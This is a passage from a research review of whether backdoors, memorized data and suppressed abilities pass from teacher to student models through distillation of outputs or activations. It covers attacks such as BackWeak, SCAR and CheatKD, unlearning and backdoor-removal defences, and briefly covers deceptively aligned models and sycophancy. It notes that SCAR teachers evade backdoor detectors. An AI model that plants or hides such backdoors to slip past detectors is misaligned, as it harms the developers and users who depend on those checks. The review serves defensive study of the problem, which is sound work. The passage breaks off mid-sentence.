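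A backdoored teacher can make its student look safer. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, used teachers that refused harmful requests very reliably unless a trigger was present. When 3% of the distillation prompts contained the trigger, a student with 3 billion parameters complied with about 67% of harmful requests that included the trigger and under 5% of those that didn't. Before distillation, it had complied with more of the harmful requests without the trigger. With only ten triggered prompts, the backdoor was almost absent after 8 passes through the data, but after 16 the student complied with triggered requests at the same 67% rate.

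In most of these settings, the backdoor appeared earlier when the teacher scored the student's 16 most likely tokens than when it scored only the token the student had written. A likely reason, described by Song and Zheng, is that a low score for a single token makes the student less likely to write it but doesn't show which token the teacher would have scored higher.

More detailed scores thus speed up the transfer, but they don't fully explain the advantage of on-policy training. When Fu and colleagues applied the same loss, with the same full probabilities, to text written by the teacher, attack success was only 53.3%. Using text written by the student instead added 36 percentage points, while replacing text with logits had added 5.

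### Memorized data

Memorized facts are a cleaner test of what probabilities can carry, because a student can't infer them without information from the teacher. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, trained a small teacher network to memorize points with one of three randomly chosen labels. They trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the rest. Students scored about 30%, no better than chance, when trained on the labels alone, and about 50% when trained on the teacher's probabilities. In a similar experiment with a small transformer that had memorized sums, some students recovered all the held-out answers.

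The probabilities describe the shape of the teacher's function around each training point, and with enough of them the student can reconstruct the function elsewhere. The student copied the teacher much less closely at a low temperature than at a high one, because the probabilities were then almost the same as plain labels.

The result does not carry over to long passages of memorized text. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) looked for passages that a teacher with 12 billion parameters could recite word for word but an ordinary model of the student's size could not. They found 1,955, and students trained on logits could recite only 18 of them. Text distillation passed on 2.7 times as many such passages, although the two methods produced similar amounts of memorization overall. Raising the temperature reduced recitation,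 whereas it increased leakage in Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments.

The difference probably lies in what the student has to reproduce. To recite a passage, it must give the highest probability to the right token 50 times in a row. Training on text teaches it a single token at each position, whereas training on softened probabilities encourages it to spread probability over several. A general tendency to refuse or to give bad advice doesn't require that precision. A richer target is therefore not more dangerous for every kind of hidden content.

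### From probabilities to activations

Moving from text to logits mainly removes sampling noise, and a student that already matches the full probabilities has no such noise left to remove. The trend from text to logits therefore can't simply be extended to activations. Any further gain from activations would have to come from the different weighting of errors or the discarded information described earlier, and no experiment in this section tests either.

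Activation distillation could add the most over logit distillation for rare triggers, since logits transferred little or nothing specific to them. But parts of a rare trigger seldom occur in the training prompts, so activations may transfer little too. Repeating Mansurov and colleagues' experiment with one more loss, on the teacher's hidden states for the same 3,000 questions, and a set of unrelated odd strings for comparison could settle the question.

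## Backdoored image classifiers distilled from outputs and from features

Researchers have trained some students on a backdoored image classifier's outputs and others on its features, using the same clean images. This comparison is missing for language models. In one of the two studies that used several students each, features passed on more of the backdoor than output probabilities did, and in the other they passed on somewhat less. Both studies have problems that make it hard to attribute the difference to the features, and neither contains a clear case of a backdoor that passed to students through features but not through outputs.

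### Two studies with opposite results

Wang and Zhao (2025), in *BackWeak*, fine-tuned a clean classifier until an almost invisible pattern in the image made it choose one particular class. They gave half the training images to the attacker and half to the developer, so the students saw only clean images that had played no part in creating the backdoor. On their harder dataset, ImageNet-50, which has photographs from 50 classes, the backdoor in the ResNet-34 teacher worked on 99.9% of images with the pattern.

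*Taught Well Learned Ill*, by Chen and colleagues, presents SCAR, an attack in which the teacher classifies triggered images correctly and the backdoor appears only in students distilled from it. On a similar set of 50 ImageNet classes, the trigger worked on 2% of images with the teacher and on more than half with every student. Backdoor detectors that examine the teacher therefore have little to find. One of them, Neural Cleanse, flagged no classes in a ResNet-50 teacher and two wrong classes in a VGG-19 teacher.

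Both studies used three kinds of target: the teacher's output probabilities, its features, and a third kind labelled "relation-based" in both papers. This third kind comes from a 2022 method by Huang and colleagues that compares correlations between the teacher's and student's predictions. It doesn't use hidden activations, so it is another form of output distillation. The table shows the attack success rate, followed by the accuracy on clean images in brackets.

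| Attack | Student | Output probabilities | Features | Output correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackWeak | MobileNet-V2 | 81% (76%) | 97% (68%) | 96% (74%) |
| BackWeak | ShuffleNet-V2 | 70% (76%) | 99% (69%) | 79% (74%) |
| BackWeak | DenseNet-121 | 76% (75%) | 92% (63%) | 95% (74%) |
| SCAR | MobileNet-V2 | 82% (64%) | 74% (64%) | 92% (63%) |
| SCAR | ShuffleNet-V2 | 73% (63%) | 58% (62%) | 63% (64%) |
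| SCAR | EfficientViT | 54% (60%) | 53% (57%) | 61% (58%) |

The BackWeak gap between features and probabilities mostly disappears on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Students of the ResNet-34 teacher averaged 97% when distilled from probabilities and 96% when distilled from features. With other teachers, students distilled from features sometimes scored much lower. For example, a ShuffleNet student of a VGG-16 teacher reached 99% from probabilities but only 54% from features. Across all datasets and teachers, students scored higher with features than with probabilities in 7 of 12 BackWeak comparisons and 3 of 12 SCAR comparisons.

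Neither study gives error bars, and Chen and colleagues cite limited time and computing resources as the reason. The test sets are large enough to keep sampling error under one percentage point, but nobody has measured how much the results vary between training runs. BackWeak's side experiments partly make up for this. They include MobileNet students of eight ImageNet-50 teachers that differ in trigger strength and in how the attacker planted the backdoor. For all eight teachers, the backdoor worked more often in students trained on features than in students trained on probabilities, by 7 to 33 percentage points. The difference on ImageNet-50 is therefore probably real, at least for MobileNet students, although its size is very uncertain. Output distillation also gave unstable results, with the backdoor working 43% to 89% of the time in students trained on probabilities, even though it worked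 at least 97% of the time in every teacher.

### Triggers that work without a backdoor

A trigger can fool even a clean model, so Wang and Zhao also tested each trigger on students of a clean teacher. On ImageNet-50, BackWeak's trigger worked on only 2% to 4% of images with these students, so nearly all of its success with the backdoored teacher's students must come from the backdoor.

The control gave a very different result for ADBA, a 2021 attack that Wang and Zhao reimplemented. On CIFAR-10, backdooring the teacher did not raise the trigger's average success rate in the students. The trigger worked on 85% to 97% of images when the teacher was clean, and on 90% to 97% when it was backdoored.

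SCAR's trigger probably has the same problem. Chen and colleagues optimize it to fool both a clean teacher and that teacher's clean student before they train the compromised teacher. They compare it to a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes ordinary classifiers mislabel most images, and suggest that any accurate model trained on similar data is likely to be vulnerable. Yet their results list an attack success rate of exactly 0 for every clean model. Even without a trigger, an imperfect classifier will occasionally choose the target class by mistake, so these zeros look more like placeholders than measurements.

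Wang and Zhao tested the suspicion with a simplified version of SCAR on CIFAR-10. They trained the teacher to ignore the trigger, left out SCAR's simulation of the distillation process, and varied how much the trigger could change each pixel. The table's second column shows how many percentage points the trigger added to a clean teacher's rate of choosing the target class. The other columns show the attack success rates of MobileNet students.

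| Largest pixel change (out of 255) | Increase for a clean teacher | Output probabilities | Features | Output correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14 | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 16 | 70 | 33% | 34% | 30% |
| 24 | 88 | 61% | 67% | 69% |
| 32 | 90 | 87% | 84% | 88% |

The attack succeeded more often on students when its trigger was better at fooling clean models, and the choice of distillation target made little difference. When BackWeak's weaker trigger replaced SCAR's, the attack success rate was only about 2% for all three targets. Chen and colleagues also found in their own tests that the attack failed with an ordinary white patch as the trigger, with a success rate of no more than 1.5% on any MobileNet student.

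SCAR's distillation-specific training still matters. When Chen and colleagues removed the simulated student from their method, the attack's success rate on the EfficientViT student trained on probabilities fell from 86% to 31% on CIFAR-10. But without a student distilled from a clean teacher for comparison, it is impossible to tell how much of the remaining success comes from the teacher.

Because the SCAR teacher resists the trigger, a student that copied it perfectly would resist it too, so a lower attack success rate could be a sign of closer copying. The SCAR students trained on features may therefore have been less vulnerable because they acquired more of the teacher's resistance. In that case, the two studies would not disagree.

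Two other SCAR results fit this interpretation. Without the simulated student, EfficientViT's rate was 31% when it was distilled from probabilities and 54% from output correlations, but only 5% from features, close to the teacher's 3%. When Chen and colleagues raised the weight of the feature loss from 1 to 5, the MobileNet student's rate fell slightly, from 99.9% to 95.8%, while the rates for the two output targets stayed at about 99.9%. However, these are single runs, and Wang and Zhao's simplified version showed no consistent difference between the targets. The interpretation is a hypothesis that a trigger-only control could test.

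### How strongly the student follows the teacher

BackWeak's trigger passes the control, so its results deserve more weight. But its feature students on ImageNet-50 were 6 to 12 points less accurate than the students trained on probabilities. Equally inaccurate students of a clean teacher chose the target class on only 3% to 4% of triggered images, so lower accuracy alone doesn't explain the higher attack success. The lower accuracy may mean that the feature students followed the teacher more closely and learned less from the true labels.

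All the students trained on probabilities also learned from the correct label of each image. When Wang and Zhao raised the teacher's share of the loss from 0.1 to 0.9 on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate on the students rose from 19% to 99%, while their clean accuracy fell from 90% to 88%. Temperature had a similarly large effect, with attack success of only 21% at a temperature of 1, against 97% at the default of 5. A developer who distils from probabilities would therefore pass on far less of this backdoor than one who matches features, if they either used a low temperature or gave the labels more weight.

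The ADBA attack left the ImageNet-50 teacher with a clean accuracy of only 27%. Students trained on that teacher's probabilities and on labels still reached 52% to 54%, presumably because the labels corrected many of the teacher's mistakes. Students trained on features reached only 14% to 20%, which suggests that they followed the teacher closely and made little use of any labels they had.

The students trained on output correlations allow a comparison at more similar accuracy. In the main ImageNet-50 experiment, they were at most 2 points less accurate than the students trained on probabilities, but their attack success was 9 to 19 points higher. For DenseNet, accuracy differed by only 0.2 points and attack success by 19 points. Output correlations transmitted more of the backdoor than features did for four of the eight teachers tested with MobileNet, and less for the other four.

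A different output loss can therefore close most of the gap. This loss gives the teacher's terms a combined weight of 4, against 1 for the labels, while the probability loss splits the weight evenly. The losses have different scales, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that students trained with this loss were pushed harder to match the teacher. On ImageNet-50, features may have outperformed probabilities more because of the form and weight of the loss than because of access to hidden activations.

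The simplest trigger in BackWeak, a small white square, had almost no effect on clean CIFAR-10 models. In MobileNet students of a teacher with this backdoor, the attack success rate was 75% when they were distilled from probabilities, 87% from features and 91% from output correlations. Their clean accuracies were 90%, 83% and 89%, respectively. Again, one of the two output targets, here output correlations, transferred the backdoor at least as well as features did, and with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

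### Did the students keep the teacher's classifier?

The students trained on features may also have received the teacher's output head. Both studies take their feature method from *Knowledge Distillation with the Reused Teacher Classifier* (2022), by Defang Chen and colleagues, which introduced SimKD. In SimKD, the student matches the teacher's last hidden layer through a projection and then uses the teacher's output head. Neither study states whether its students used the teacher's head. Wang and Zhao describe their method only as "direct feature alignment", and Chen and colleagues, in the other study, describe theirs as matching intermediate representations.

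If the students did reuse the head, the comparison mixes the effect of training on activations with the effect of copying some of the teacher's weights. As in the trigger-detector example, the teacher's later layers can make a working backdoor out of a detector that a student's own layers would ignore. The BackWeak attack leaves the teacher's output head unchanged and puts the entire backdoor in the layers below it. A student that reproduced the last hidden layer and kept this head would already have a classifier suited to the copied features.

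The indirect evidence is mixed. The poor accuracy of ADBA's feature students would fit with their having kept the damaged teacher's head. But a very strong feature loss could also explain it, and the students trained on output correlations did badly there too, at 30% to 31%, although their training gave no reason to reuse the head. Another BackWeak experiment gives weak evidence against reuse, based on a five-point drop in a single run. When the attacker also changed the output head, the MobileNet student trained on features dropped from 99% to 94%, whereas a student that had copied both the features and the head should have lost little.

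The SCAR students seem to have depended less on their teacher. Chen and colleagues give one loss for all three targets, a label loss plus a distillation loss with a weight of 1. They also stopped training once a student was about as accurate as the teacher, which is why the accuracies are so similar. In a test with CINIC-10, a dataset with the same classes as CIFAR-10 but a different mix of images, the feature student was 72% accurate and the teacher 69%, so the student had evidently learned something from the labels. The two studies may therefore have tested different versions of feature distillation, which is another possible reason for their opposite results.

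### A backdoor that neither target passed on

A backdoor that barely affects the teacher's outputs on clean data is the best test of whether features carry something extra. BackWeak includes a case close to this. Wang and Zhao planted the same trigger in several CIFAR-10 teachers and varied one setting of the attacker's fine-tuning. Three of the teachers had almost perfect backdoors, but their MobileNet students differed enormously:

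| Attack success of the teacher | Clean accuracy of the teacher | Output probabilities | Features | Output correlations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 100% | 90% | 34% | 13% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 87% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

Students of a clean teacher also scored about 4%, so the first teacher passed on no measurable backdoor. If its features contained a usable trace of the trigger detector, the student trained on them did not learn it. The second teacher's backdoor transferred more through output probabilities than through features, the opposite of what we would expect if features carried backdoors that outputs did not.

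Wang and Zhao's explanation is that the first teacher learned the trigger as a separate, narrow rule, while the third gradually combined it with the features it uses for ordinary images. The third teacher's lower accuracy supports this, because it shows that planting the backdoor also changed how the teacher classified clean images. In their account, the student learns from these changes. De Muri and colleagues found similar changes in language models, where common trigger words slightly altered the teacher's probabilities even when they appeared alone.

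The null result comes from only one series of runs, with one student architecture. If the students used SimKD's target, they matched only the last hidden layer, and an earlier layer might still have contained traces of the first teacher's backdoor. The result therefore doesn't rule out transfer through activations, but it shows that matching features is not enough to copy every backdoor a teacher has.

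### Attacks designed for feature distillation

An attacker who expects the developer to distill from features can put the backdoor in the features the student is trained to match. *CheatKD* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a teacher in which the trigger drives certain neurons in a distilled layer towards fixed values. The average attack success rate was 85.7% over four datasets and six pairs of models. The paper also reports that the attack works with various distillation methods, so even a backdoor made for feature distillation is apparently not limited to it.

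*Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compared CheatKD with two older attacks, using a different feature-matching method from SimKD's. The latent backdoor attack ties the trigger to the teacher's intermediate features, and the hidden trigger attack makes triggered images resemble the target class in feature space. The table shows the range of student attack success rates across the tested model pairs.

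| Dataset | CheatKD | Latent backdoor attack | Hidden trigger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 94–96% | 74–77% | 21–24% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 55% | 50% | 6–7% |

The attacks differ greatly in how well they survive feature distillation. The two that deliberately control the teacher's intermediate features did best, as one would expect if the students were learning those features. But Chen, Zhao and colleagues didn't distil students from outputs, so the results can't show that features were necessary for the backdoors to transfer. They also didn't test the triggers on students of a clean teacher. CheatKD optimizes its trigger, so some of its success could come from a trigger that fools even classifiers without a backdoor. The CheatKD rate for one pair of models was 96% in one set of results and 90% in another, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

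In another experiment, they altered the teacher's features to weaken the backdoor before the student copied them. When they altered only the last matched layer, a student with an architecture similar to the teacher's still had an attack success rate of about 69%, compared with about 13% when they altered every matched layer. Earlier layers therefore seem to have carried a substantial part of the backdoor, which a comparison limited to the last hidden layer would miss.

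They also found that features varied more in backdoored teachers than in clean ones, typically by at least 30%. This held for CheatKD, the latent attack and BadNets, a classic attack that uses a simple patch. But a detectable difference in the features doesn't guarantee that a student will acquire the backdoor. In Chen and colleagues' SCAR experiments, a BadNets patch hardly worked on any student.

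### Transfer without a shared initialization

In all these experiments, the student's architecture differs from the teacher's. A ResNet and a MobileNet can't start from the same weights, because their layers have different shapes. Yet BackWeak transferred at rates above 90% to many students, with a trigger that did almost nothing to clean models. This kind of transfer therefore doesn't require a shared initialization, whether the student copies outputs or features.

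Subliminal learning depends much more than backdoor transfer on the teacher and student having a common starting point, probably because the subliminal student trains on data unrelated to the trait, while an image student trains on the task that the backdoor disrupts. Different architectures learn broadly similar features for recognizing the same objects, so if the attacker ties the trigger to those features, a student can learn the link through its own version of them. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the case where a teacher failed to pass on a backdoor that was separate from its ordinary task.

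The distillation data don't have to match the teacher's training data exactly either. Students distilled from a BackWeak teacher on CINIC-10 had attack success rates at least as high as those distilled on CIFAR-10, although the teacher's accuracy on CINIC-10 was only 65%. Using similar architectures didn't help much in Chen, Zhao and colleagues' experiments. With CheatKD on CIFAR-100, attack success rates were 90% to 96% for students from the teacher's own family of networks and 94% to 95% for a student from another family.

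A backdoor closely tied to a language model's ordinary work might also pass to a student with a different base model. In De Muri and colleagues' experiment, for example, a Mistral student learned a French-language backdoor from a Llama 2 teacher through output distillation. The image results can't establish that distilling from hidden states would make such transfer more likely.

Any advantage of features is also likely to be smaller in language models, at least at the last layer. ResNet-34 has 512 numbers in its last hidden layer but only 10 or 50 classes. Even exact probabilities determine that layer along at most 9 or 49 directions, so a feature target contains much more information than the outputs. A language model's full probabilities, by contrast, nearly determine its last hidden state. Matching the last hidden layer of an image classifier is therefore more like matching an earlier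 layer of a language model, or like replacing a short list of likely tokens with the complete hidden state.

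## Distillation used to remove unwanted behaviour

Researchers also use distillation to remove things a model has learned. This has worked with both outputs and activations as targets, so activation targets don't always carry the teacher's hidden dispositions. However, the defences that match activations first clean the teacher or alter its features, so they don't show that a student can safely copy the activations of an untreated teacher.

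### Suppressed abilities

Unlearning methods train a model to lose an ability, such as knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. They usually only suppress the ability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues raised image classifiers' accuracy on "forgotten" examples from around 50% to nearly 100% by fine-tuning them only on the examples they were supposed to remember.

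Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether distillation makes the removal last. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and then tried to make it forget Korean. They also trained a model with 300 million parameters on arithmetic, and tried to make it forget multiplication and division. The experiment had three steps:

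1. An unlearning method suppressed the ability.
2. A student with the same architecture but random starting weights learned to match the suppressed model's full output probabilities. The distillation data included Korean text or multiplication and division problems.
3. A simulated attacker fine-tuned the student on the forgotten material for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and keeping the best result at each point.

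The most successful method appeared to suppress the targeted abilities thoroughly. It pushed the model's predictions on the material to be forgotten towards equal probabilities for all tokens. Accuracy on multiplication and division fell from 87% to 1%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell by 8 percentage points. The loss on Korean text rose from 3.5 to 12.4, about what uniform guessing would give, while the loss on English barely changed.

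The suppressed models quickly regained their abilities under attack, but the distilled students relearned much more slowly. Some were almost as slow as an oracle, meaning a model trained from scratch without the material to be unlearned. In the discussion under the LessWrong version of *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues note that even the oracle reached about 50% accuracy on multiplication and division during the attack. Slow relearning is therefore the best result to expect from a student.

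Another experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why it matters that the student starts from random weights. They trained the original model, which had both abilities, to match the oracle's outputs. It matched them almost perfectly, even on the material it was meant to forget, but it relearned that material much faster than the oracle did. A student that started from random weights and trained on the same outputs relearned it about as slowly as the oracle. The two students behaved almost identically before relearning, so the difference must come from what remained in the first student's weights.

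A partly fresh start helps too. In a method called UNDO, the student starts from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model is removed. A higher $\alpha$ made relearning slower but required more distillation to repair the damage. Closing half the robustness gap between the suppressed model and the oracle took around 30% of the compute needed to train the oracle, and closing the whole gap took 60–80%. On a real model, Gemma-2-2B, the damage was hard to repair with the available data, only 0.015% of the amount used in its original training. With $\alpha = 0.25$, its score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell from 55% to 49%, and with $\alpha = 0.6$ it fell to 25%, which is chance level.

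Outputs can still leak an ability if the suppression is incomplete. Lee and colleagues trained a small model not to tell stories involving trees, but a student distilled from its logits was still vulnerable to relearning. In a related test, they kept the unwanted material out of the distillation data instead of suppressing the teacher's ability. The student still acquired the ability when the remaining data was similar to the unwanted material, but not when the two were as different as English and Korean. Backdoors similarly leak through logits when a prompt contains part of the trigger.

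In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee suggests that distillation might help with a deceptively aligned model, which behaves safely while keeping unsafe tendencies. Lee's reasoning is that a newly initialized student would learn the safe behaviour but not the hidden tendencies, because hidden traits don't transfer without a shared initialization. That premise is too strong, since a backdoor has passed from Llama 2 to Mistral, and others have passed between image classifiers with different architectures. Knowing Korean requires a lot of structure in the weights, which nearly uniform output probabilities can't convey, but a tendency may need only a small change, which may show faintly in the outputs.

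### Would hidden states bring the ability back?

Lee and colleagues trained their student models only to match teacher outputs. The paper lists experiments with activation-based distillation among its contributions but reports no results from them.

A small example suggests what might happen. Suppose that a model's answer on the forgotten task is $s\,g(x)$, where the hidden feature $g(x)$ computes the right answer and the weight $s$ passes it to the output. Unlearning sets $s$ to 0 and leaves $g$ alone. The output is then zero for every question, so a student that copies outputs learns nothing about $g$. A student that copies hidden states can learn $g$ and is missing only $s$. If an attacker retrains $s$ with a squared error, a learning rate of 0.1 and an average $g^2$ of 1, then after $n$ steps

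$$s_n = 1 - 0.9^n$$

which is 96% of the original value after 30 steps. The student that copied outputs would have to learn the whole function $g$.

Real unlearning changes many weights, so the feature may not survive intact. The unlearning method may also matter. Two of Lee and colleagues' methods constrain only the outputs, which could leave useful features in most layers. The third, RMU, pushes the activations at chosen layers towards a random direction when the input contains material to be forgotten. Matching those layers would mostly copy noise, but earlier layers might still process Korean normally.

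Hidden-state matching is also more likely to transfer a suppressed ability than to transfer a backdoor with a rare trigger. Clean prompts don't activate the trigger detector, but Korean text in the distillation data would activate whatever remains of the teacher's Korean features. A developer could reduce this risk by distilling only on English text.

To test this, researchers could train four randomly initialised students on the same data, two from the suppressed teacher and two from the oracle. In each pair, one student would match only the teacher's logits and the other would also match its hidden states. The researchers would then retrain all four on Korean. The oracle's students serve as controls because matching hidden states might help any student learn a new language faster. If the ability passes through hidden states, matching them should speed up relearning much more for the suppressed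 teacher's student than for the oracle's. Retraining the students on a third language that neither teacher had seen would show whether the advantage was specific to Korean.

### Cleaning a backdoored classifier with attention maps

Researchers have used activation targets to remove backdoors from image classifiers since at least 2021, when Li, Lyu and colleagues introduced the defence in *Neural Attention Distillation*. The defender starts with a backdoored classifier and a small set of clean, labelled images. They fine-tune a copy of the classifier on these images, which weakens the backdoor, and use this copy as the teacher. The original classifier is the student, and they train it on the same images to match both the labels and the teacher's attention maps.

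These maps differ from the attention weights in a language model. A convolutional layer produces $C$ channels, each with one activation $F_i$ at every location in the image. The attention map adds up their squares at each location:

$$A(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} F_i^2$$

After each of three groups of layers, the loss normalizes the teacher's and student's maps and measures the distance between them. The map shows where in the image the network responds strongly, but not which channels respond. Rotating the vector of channel activations at any location would leave the map unchanged. Like a relation-based target, the map therefore can't specify which direction in the student should detect a trigger.

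Li, Lyu and colleagues prefer attention maps to raw features partly because a trigger's effect may be scattered over many channels. They also argue that the maps give backdoor neurons a training signal even when clean images don't activate them. This seems wrong for a neuron whose activation $F_i$ is exactly zero, because the derivative of $F_i^2$ is $2F_i$, which is then also zero.

With clean images equal to 5% of the training data, the full method reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 99% to 7%, and accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Fine-tuning alone left the attack success rate at 37%. With clean images equal to only 1% of the training data, the full method left it at 36%.

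Changing the teacher had a large effect on attack success. It fell only slightly when the untreated backdoored model was the teacher for the fine-tuned one, but drastically when the teacher was fine-tuned, even if the student had been fine-tuned too. In a test with one attack, teachers trained from scratch on the clean images reduced the student's attack success from 100% to between 3% and 5%, although they were only 61% to 65% accurate.

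When Huo and Wolter (2025), in *NT-ML*, tested the method on a different network and a partly different set of attacks, its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was much smaller. The table gives average attack success rates. Those for Huo and Wolter are calculated from their results for individual attacks, because two of their printed averages don't match those results.

| Study | Dataset | No defence | Fine-tuning alone | Neural attention distillation |
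|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Lyu and colleagues | Mostly CIFAR-10 | 99% | 37% | 7% |
| Huo and Wolter | CIFAR-10 | 94% | 13% | 12% |
| Huo and Wolter | GTSRB (traffic signs) | 78% | 31% | 25% |
| Huo and Wolter | CIFAR-100 | 84% | 6% | 3% |

Huo and Wolter were promoting their own defence, so they may have tuned neural attention distillation less carefully than its inventors, who chose a different attention-loss weight for each attack. Even so, most of the benefit in Huo and Wolter's tests came from training on clean, labelled images. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, also found that neural attention distillation left a non-negligible attack success rate. They removed more of the backdoor by also matching relations among attention maps.

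All these tests measured attack success immediately after the defence. Neural attention distillation starts from the backdoored weights. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a student with a similar starting point matched the oracle but relearned quickly. By analogy, the defence may suppress the backdoor without removing it. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning the cleaned model on a few triggered images and comparing it with a model that never had the backdoor.

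### Poisoned encoders

*Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed evidence on the student's starting weights. An encoder turns an image into a list of features, which other developers use to train their own classifiers. In one attack, BadEncoder, the attacker trains the encoder to give triggered images features like those of a target class. In the other, BASSL, the attacker only adds triggered images to the encoder's training data.

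Han and colleagues fine-tuned each poisoned encoder on 5% of the clean training images and used the result as the teacher. They then distilled it into students with different starting weights by matching attention maps on the same images. Finally, they trained new classifiers on the students' features for three tasks. The table gives the average attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets.

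| Encoder | BadEncoder | BASSL |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned encoder, no defence | 99% (76%) | 62% (73%) |
| Fine-tuned teacher | 22% (68%) | 14% (70%) |
| Student that started from the poisoned encoder | 28% (70%) | 9% (71%) |
| Student that started from random weights | 17% (70%) | 6% (70%) |
| Student that first trained on the clean images | 15% (69%) | 9% (70%) |

With BadEncoder, the student that started from poisoned weights kept more of the backdoor than its teacher had. With both attacks, most of the reduction in attack success came from fine-tuning the teacher. Some of the remaining attack success may not be due to a backdoor, because Han and colleagues' formula also counts triggered images that really belong to the target class. A clean model would therefore score about 10% on a task with ten equally common classes.

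Han and colleagues also compared six losses, using the student that first trained on clean images. Averaged over both attacks, matching raw features left an attack success rate of 13.9%, and matching attention maps left 12.1%, both with a clean accuracy of 69.5%. Two relation-based losses left attack success rates of 14.3% and 15.8%, with clean accuracies of 63% and 65%. Copying a cleaned teacher's raw features was almost as safe as copying the coarser attention maps. The experiment can't show what each loss would have passed on from an untreated teacher, because they cleaned every teacher first.

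### Altering the features before the student copies them

A developer who wants a smaller model may prefer to clean the features during distillation. RobustKD, the defence that Chen, Zhao and colleagues developed after observing that features vary more in backdoored teachers, does this by adding a mask to the teacher's features at every matched layer:

$$F_T' = F_T + m\,p$$

Here $p$ is a tensor of the same shape as the features and $m$ sets the strength of the change. The defender optimizes the mask to reduce the variance of the features, while a second loss keeps them useful for classifying clean images. The student then learns to match $F_T'$ instead of $F_T$.

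Across four datasets and several pairs of models, students that copied the untreated features had an average attack success rate of 85% for CheatKD and 71% for the latent backdoor attack. With RobustKD, these rates fell to 7% and 5%, and accuracy fell by two to three points. The teachers and student architectures were the same in both conditions, so this is fairly direct evidence that the features carried the backdoor. The CheatKD trigger seldom fooled students trained on the altered features, which also suggests that it doesn't simply fool every classifier.

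The defence may work less well in practice, because the published algorithm sets the mask strength partly by measuring the attack success rate, which a defender can't measure without knowing the trigger. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't extend to logit-based or relation-based distillation without further changes.

### What decides whether the backdoor survives

In all these image experiments, the student copied activations on clean images, so the choice of inputs can't explain why the backdoor mostly disappeared in some cases and survived in others. The cases differ in other ways:

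| Method | Source of the activations | Student's starting weights | Output head | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural attention distillation | Fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model | The backdoored model | The backdoored model's, trained further | 7% |
| Distillation of BadEncoder | Fine-tuned copy of the poisoned encoder | Poisoned, random or trained on clean images | New | 15–28% |
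| RobustKD against CheatKD | Backdoored teacher with altered features | New network | Apparently the student's own | 7% |
| Plain feature distillation of CheatKD | Untreated backdoored teacher | New network | Apparently the student's own | 85% |

The source of the activations seems to matter most. The last two rows differ only in whether the defender altered the teacher's features, and the backdoor survived only when the defender left them unaltered. Training a new student from scratch can't protect it if its training target contains the backdoor, but it helps when someone has cleaned the target.

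The output head matters less than the trigger-detector example suggested. With neural attention distillation, the student kept the backdoored model's head and still lost most of the backdoor. The undefended BadEncoder, by contrast, passed its backdoor to new heads in 99% of cases. A new head can ignore a separate trigger detector, but not features that make a triggered image look like a member of the target class. If a language model's backdoor similarly gave a triggered request the hidden state of an ordinary request with a different answer, training new later layers might not remove it either, though nobody seems to have tested this.

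### Attacks that don't anticipate distillation

These defences may look better than they are because researchers mostly tested them on attacks that weren't designed to survive distillation. The six attacks in the original test of neural attention distillation date from 2017 to 2020. In Huo and Wolter's tests of that defence, a label-consistent attack on CIFAR-10 still succeeded 45% of the time, although Li, Lyu and colleagues had reduced a similar attack's success rate to 9%. BPP, an attack with a nearly invisible trigger, still succeeded 64% of the time on GTSRB.

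Han and colleagues tried three more recent attacks on encoders. Distillation reduced CTRL's success rate from 44% to about 10% and DRUPE's from 77% to about 11%, but BLTO's only from 52% to 41%. BLTO optimizes the trigger together with the encoder's features, which Han and colleagues think entangles the backdoor with the features of ordinary images. The teacher's features are hardest to clean when the backdoor and the ordinary task share them, and the same explanation fits the image classifiers whose backdoors passed to students most easily.

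RobustKD is a partial exception to the criticism, because Chen, Zhao and colleagues chose to test it against the two attacks that had survived plain feature distillation. They also tested an attacker who knew about the defence and trained the teacher to keep its feature variance low. That attacker still succeeded on 13% to 19% of triggered images. But none of these studies tested BackWeak or SCAR, two attacks designed with distillation in mind. SCAR would be particularly hard for a defender who cleans the teacher first, because its teacher already classifies triggered images correctly, so the defender has no obvious way to tell whether the cleaning has worked.

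## Language models trained towards outputs or towards activations

For language models, the closest match to the image comparisons comes from consistency training, which tries to make a model respond to a prompt with a misleading cue as it would to the same prompt without the cue. The cue might be a user's stated preference for a wrong answer, which can lead the model to agree (sycophancy), or a role-play that hides a dangerous request to get the model to answer it (a jailbreak). The model can learn to ignore the cue by copying either its own output or its own activations on the prompt without it.

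### A model that copies itself

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared the two targets. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), an earlier method by Chua and colleagues, uses outputs. The model with its original weights $\theta_0$ writes a response $y$ to the clean prompt $x_c$. It then trains to give the same response to the wrapped prompt $x_w$, which contains the cue:

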